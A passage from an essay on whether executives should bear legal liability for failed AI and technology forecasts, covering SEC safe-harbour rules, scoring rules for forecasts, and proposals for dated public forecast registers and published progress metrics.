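Wrong predictions cost other people money. LoSavio bought software because of a prediction that failed, and investors have put enormous sums into AI companies partly because of what their leaders forecast. Governments also listen to these forecasts, and Anthropic included its date for powerful AI in its policy advice to the White House. If an executive gains from a bold prediction and loses nothing when it fails, the harm falls on the people who relied on it.

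Liability would probably make executives say less, and share offerings provide some evidence for this. Amanda Rose, a law professor, told the SEC that leaving IPOs out of the safe harbour stops management from making nearly all public projections, which harms reasonable investors. Her claim is about revenue and similar figures, but a cautious lawyer would also advise executives against making public predictions about AGI. Whether silence is a loss depends on how good the projections would have been. The SEC was less worried than Rose about losing them, and in 2024 it also removed the safe harbour from companies that go public by merging with a listed shell.

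Legal liability for failed forecasts would discourage some warnings. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. The forecast is useful to governments if he is right, and it also advertises his product. A lawyer worried about lawsuits would advise him to stop making such forecasts, or to say only that AI may affect employment. Because the same statement is both a warning and an advertisement, courts would have trouble writing a rule that penalized the advertising without also penalizing the warning.

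The threat of damages also pushes forecasts toward caution, because investors sue when predicted good news doesn't come, and rarely because a company was too pessimistic. Suppose a forecaster gives a breakthrough probability p and faces a penalty of p² only if it doesn't happen. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is (1 − q)p², which is lowest at p = 0 whatever q is, so the safest forecast is always that the breakthrough won't happen. A proper scoring rule avoids this by also penalizing low probabilities when the breakthrough does happen.

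These objections to liability for wrong predictions are strong, but they apply much less to lies. An executive who tells investors 2027 while the company's own plans assume 2032 isn't giving an honest warning. US law can already hold that executive liable in principle, though the first route through the safe harbour may protect a lie if it comes with adequate cautionary language. Congress could close that gap by also requiring honest belief. For now, the SEC is leaning towards fewer restrictions. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said in May 2026 that he would welcome reform of the rules on what companies may say while going public, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026).

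### What companies could do instead

An executive can make a forecast much easier to score by including a date, a test and a probability, without greatly increasing the risk of a lawsuit. For example, "I think there is a 70% chance that by the end of 2028 our cars will carry paying passengers in ten cities with nobody supervising them" is legally an opinion, so it mainly has to be honest. Replacing the percentage with "probably" would add little legal protection and make the forecast harder to score.

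The company could register an executive's forecast in a dated public list that an outsider keeps and grades. It could also promise to add every later revision, since the statute doesn't require updates. The executive would still choose which forecasts to make, so the outsider should be able to add a few questions for the executive to answer.

Tying pay to the scores is risky because executives influence the events they forecast. Under the Brier score, someone who honestly reports a probability q expects a penalty of q(1 − q). That is 0.25 for an even chance and 0.09 for a chance of either 90% or 10%. An executive could therefore improve the expected score by making success more likely or by making failure nearly certain, and causing failure is usually easier. Any bonus for accuracy would have to be much smaller than the reward for success.

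Publishing the measurements behind a forecast may help most, because readers can then assess it before the deadline. Suppose that Tesla had announced in 2021 that its drivers intervened once every 100 miles (an invented figure) and that it needed one intervention per million miles. It would have needed a 10,000-fold improvement, or a little over thirteen doublings. Even with a doubling every three months, that would have taken more than three years, and anyone could have compared that with a promise for the same year. Tesla's engineers discussed the target with a regulator, but the public learned of it only through a memo that someone obtained with a records request.

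Companies will object that such figures help competitors, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence. They could still give the figures to an independent evaluator on the day of the forecast and let the evaluator publish them once the deadline has passed.
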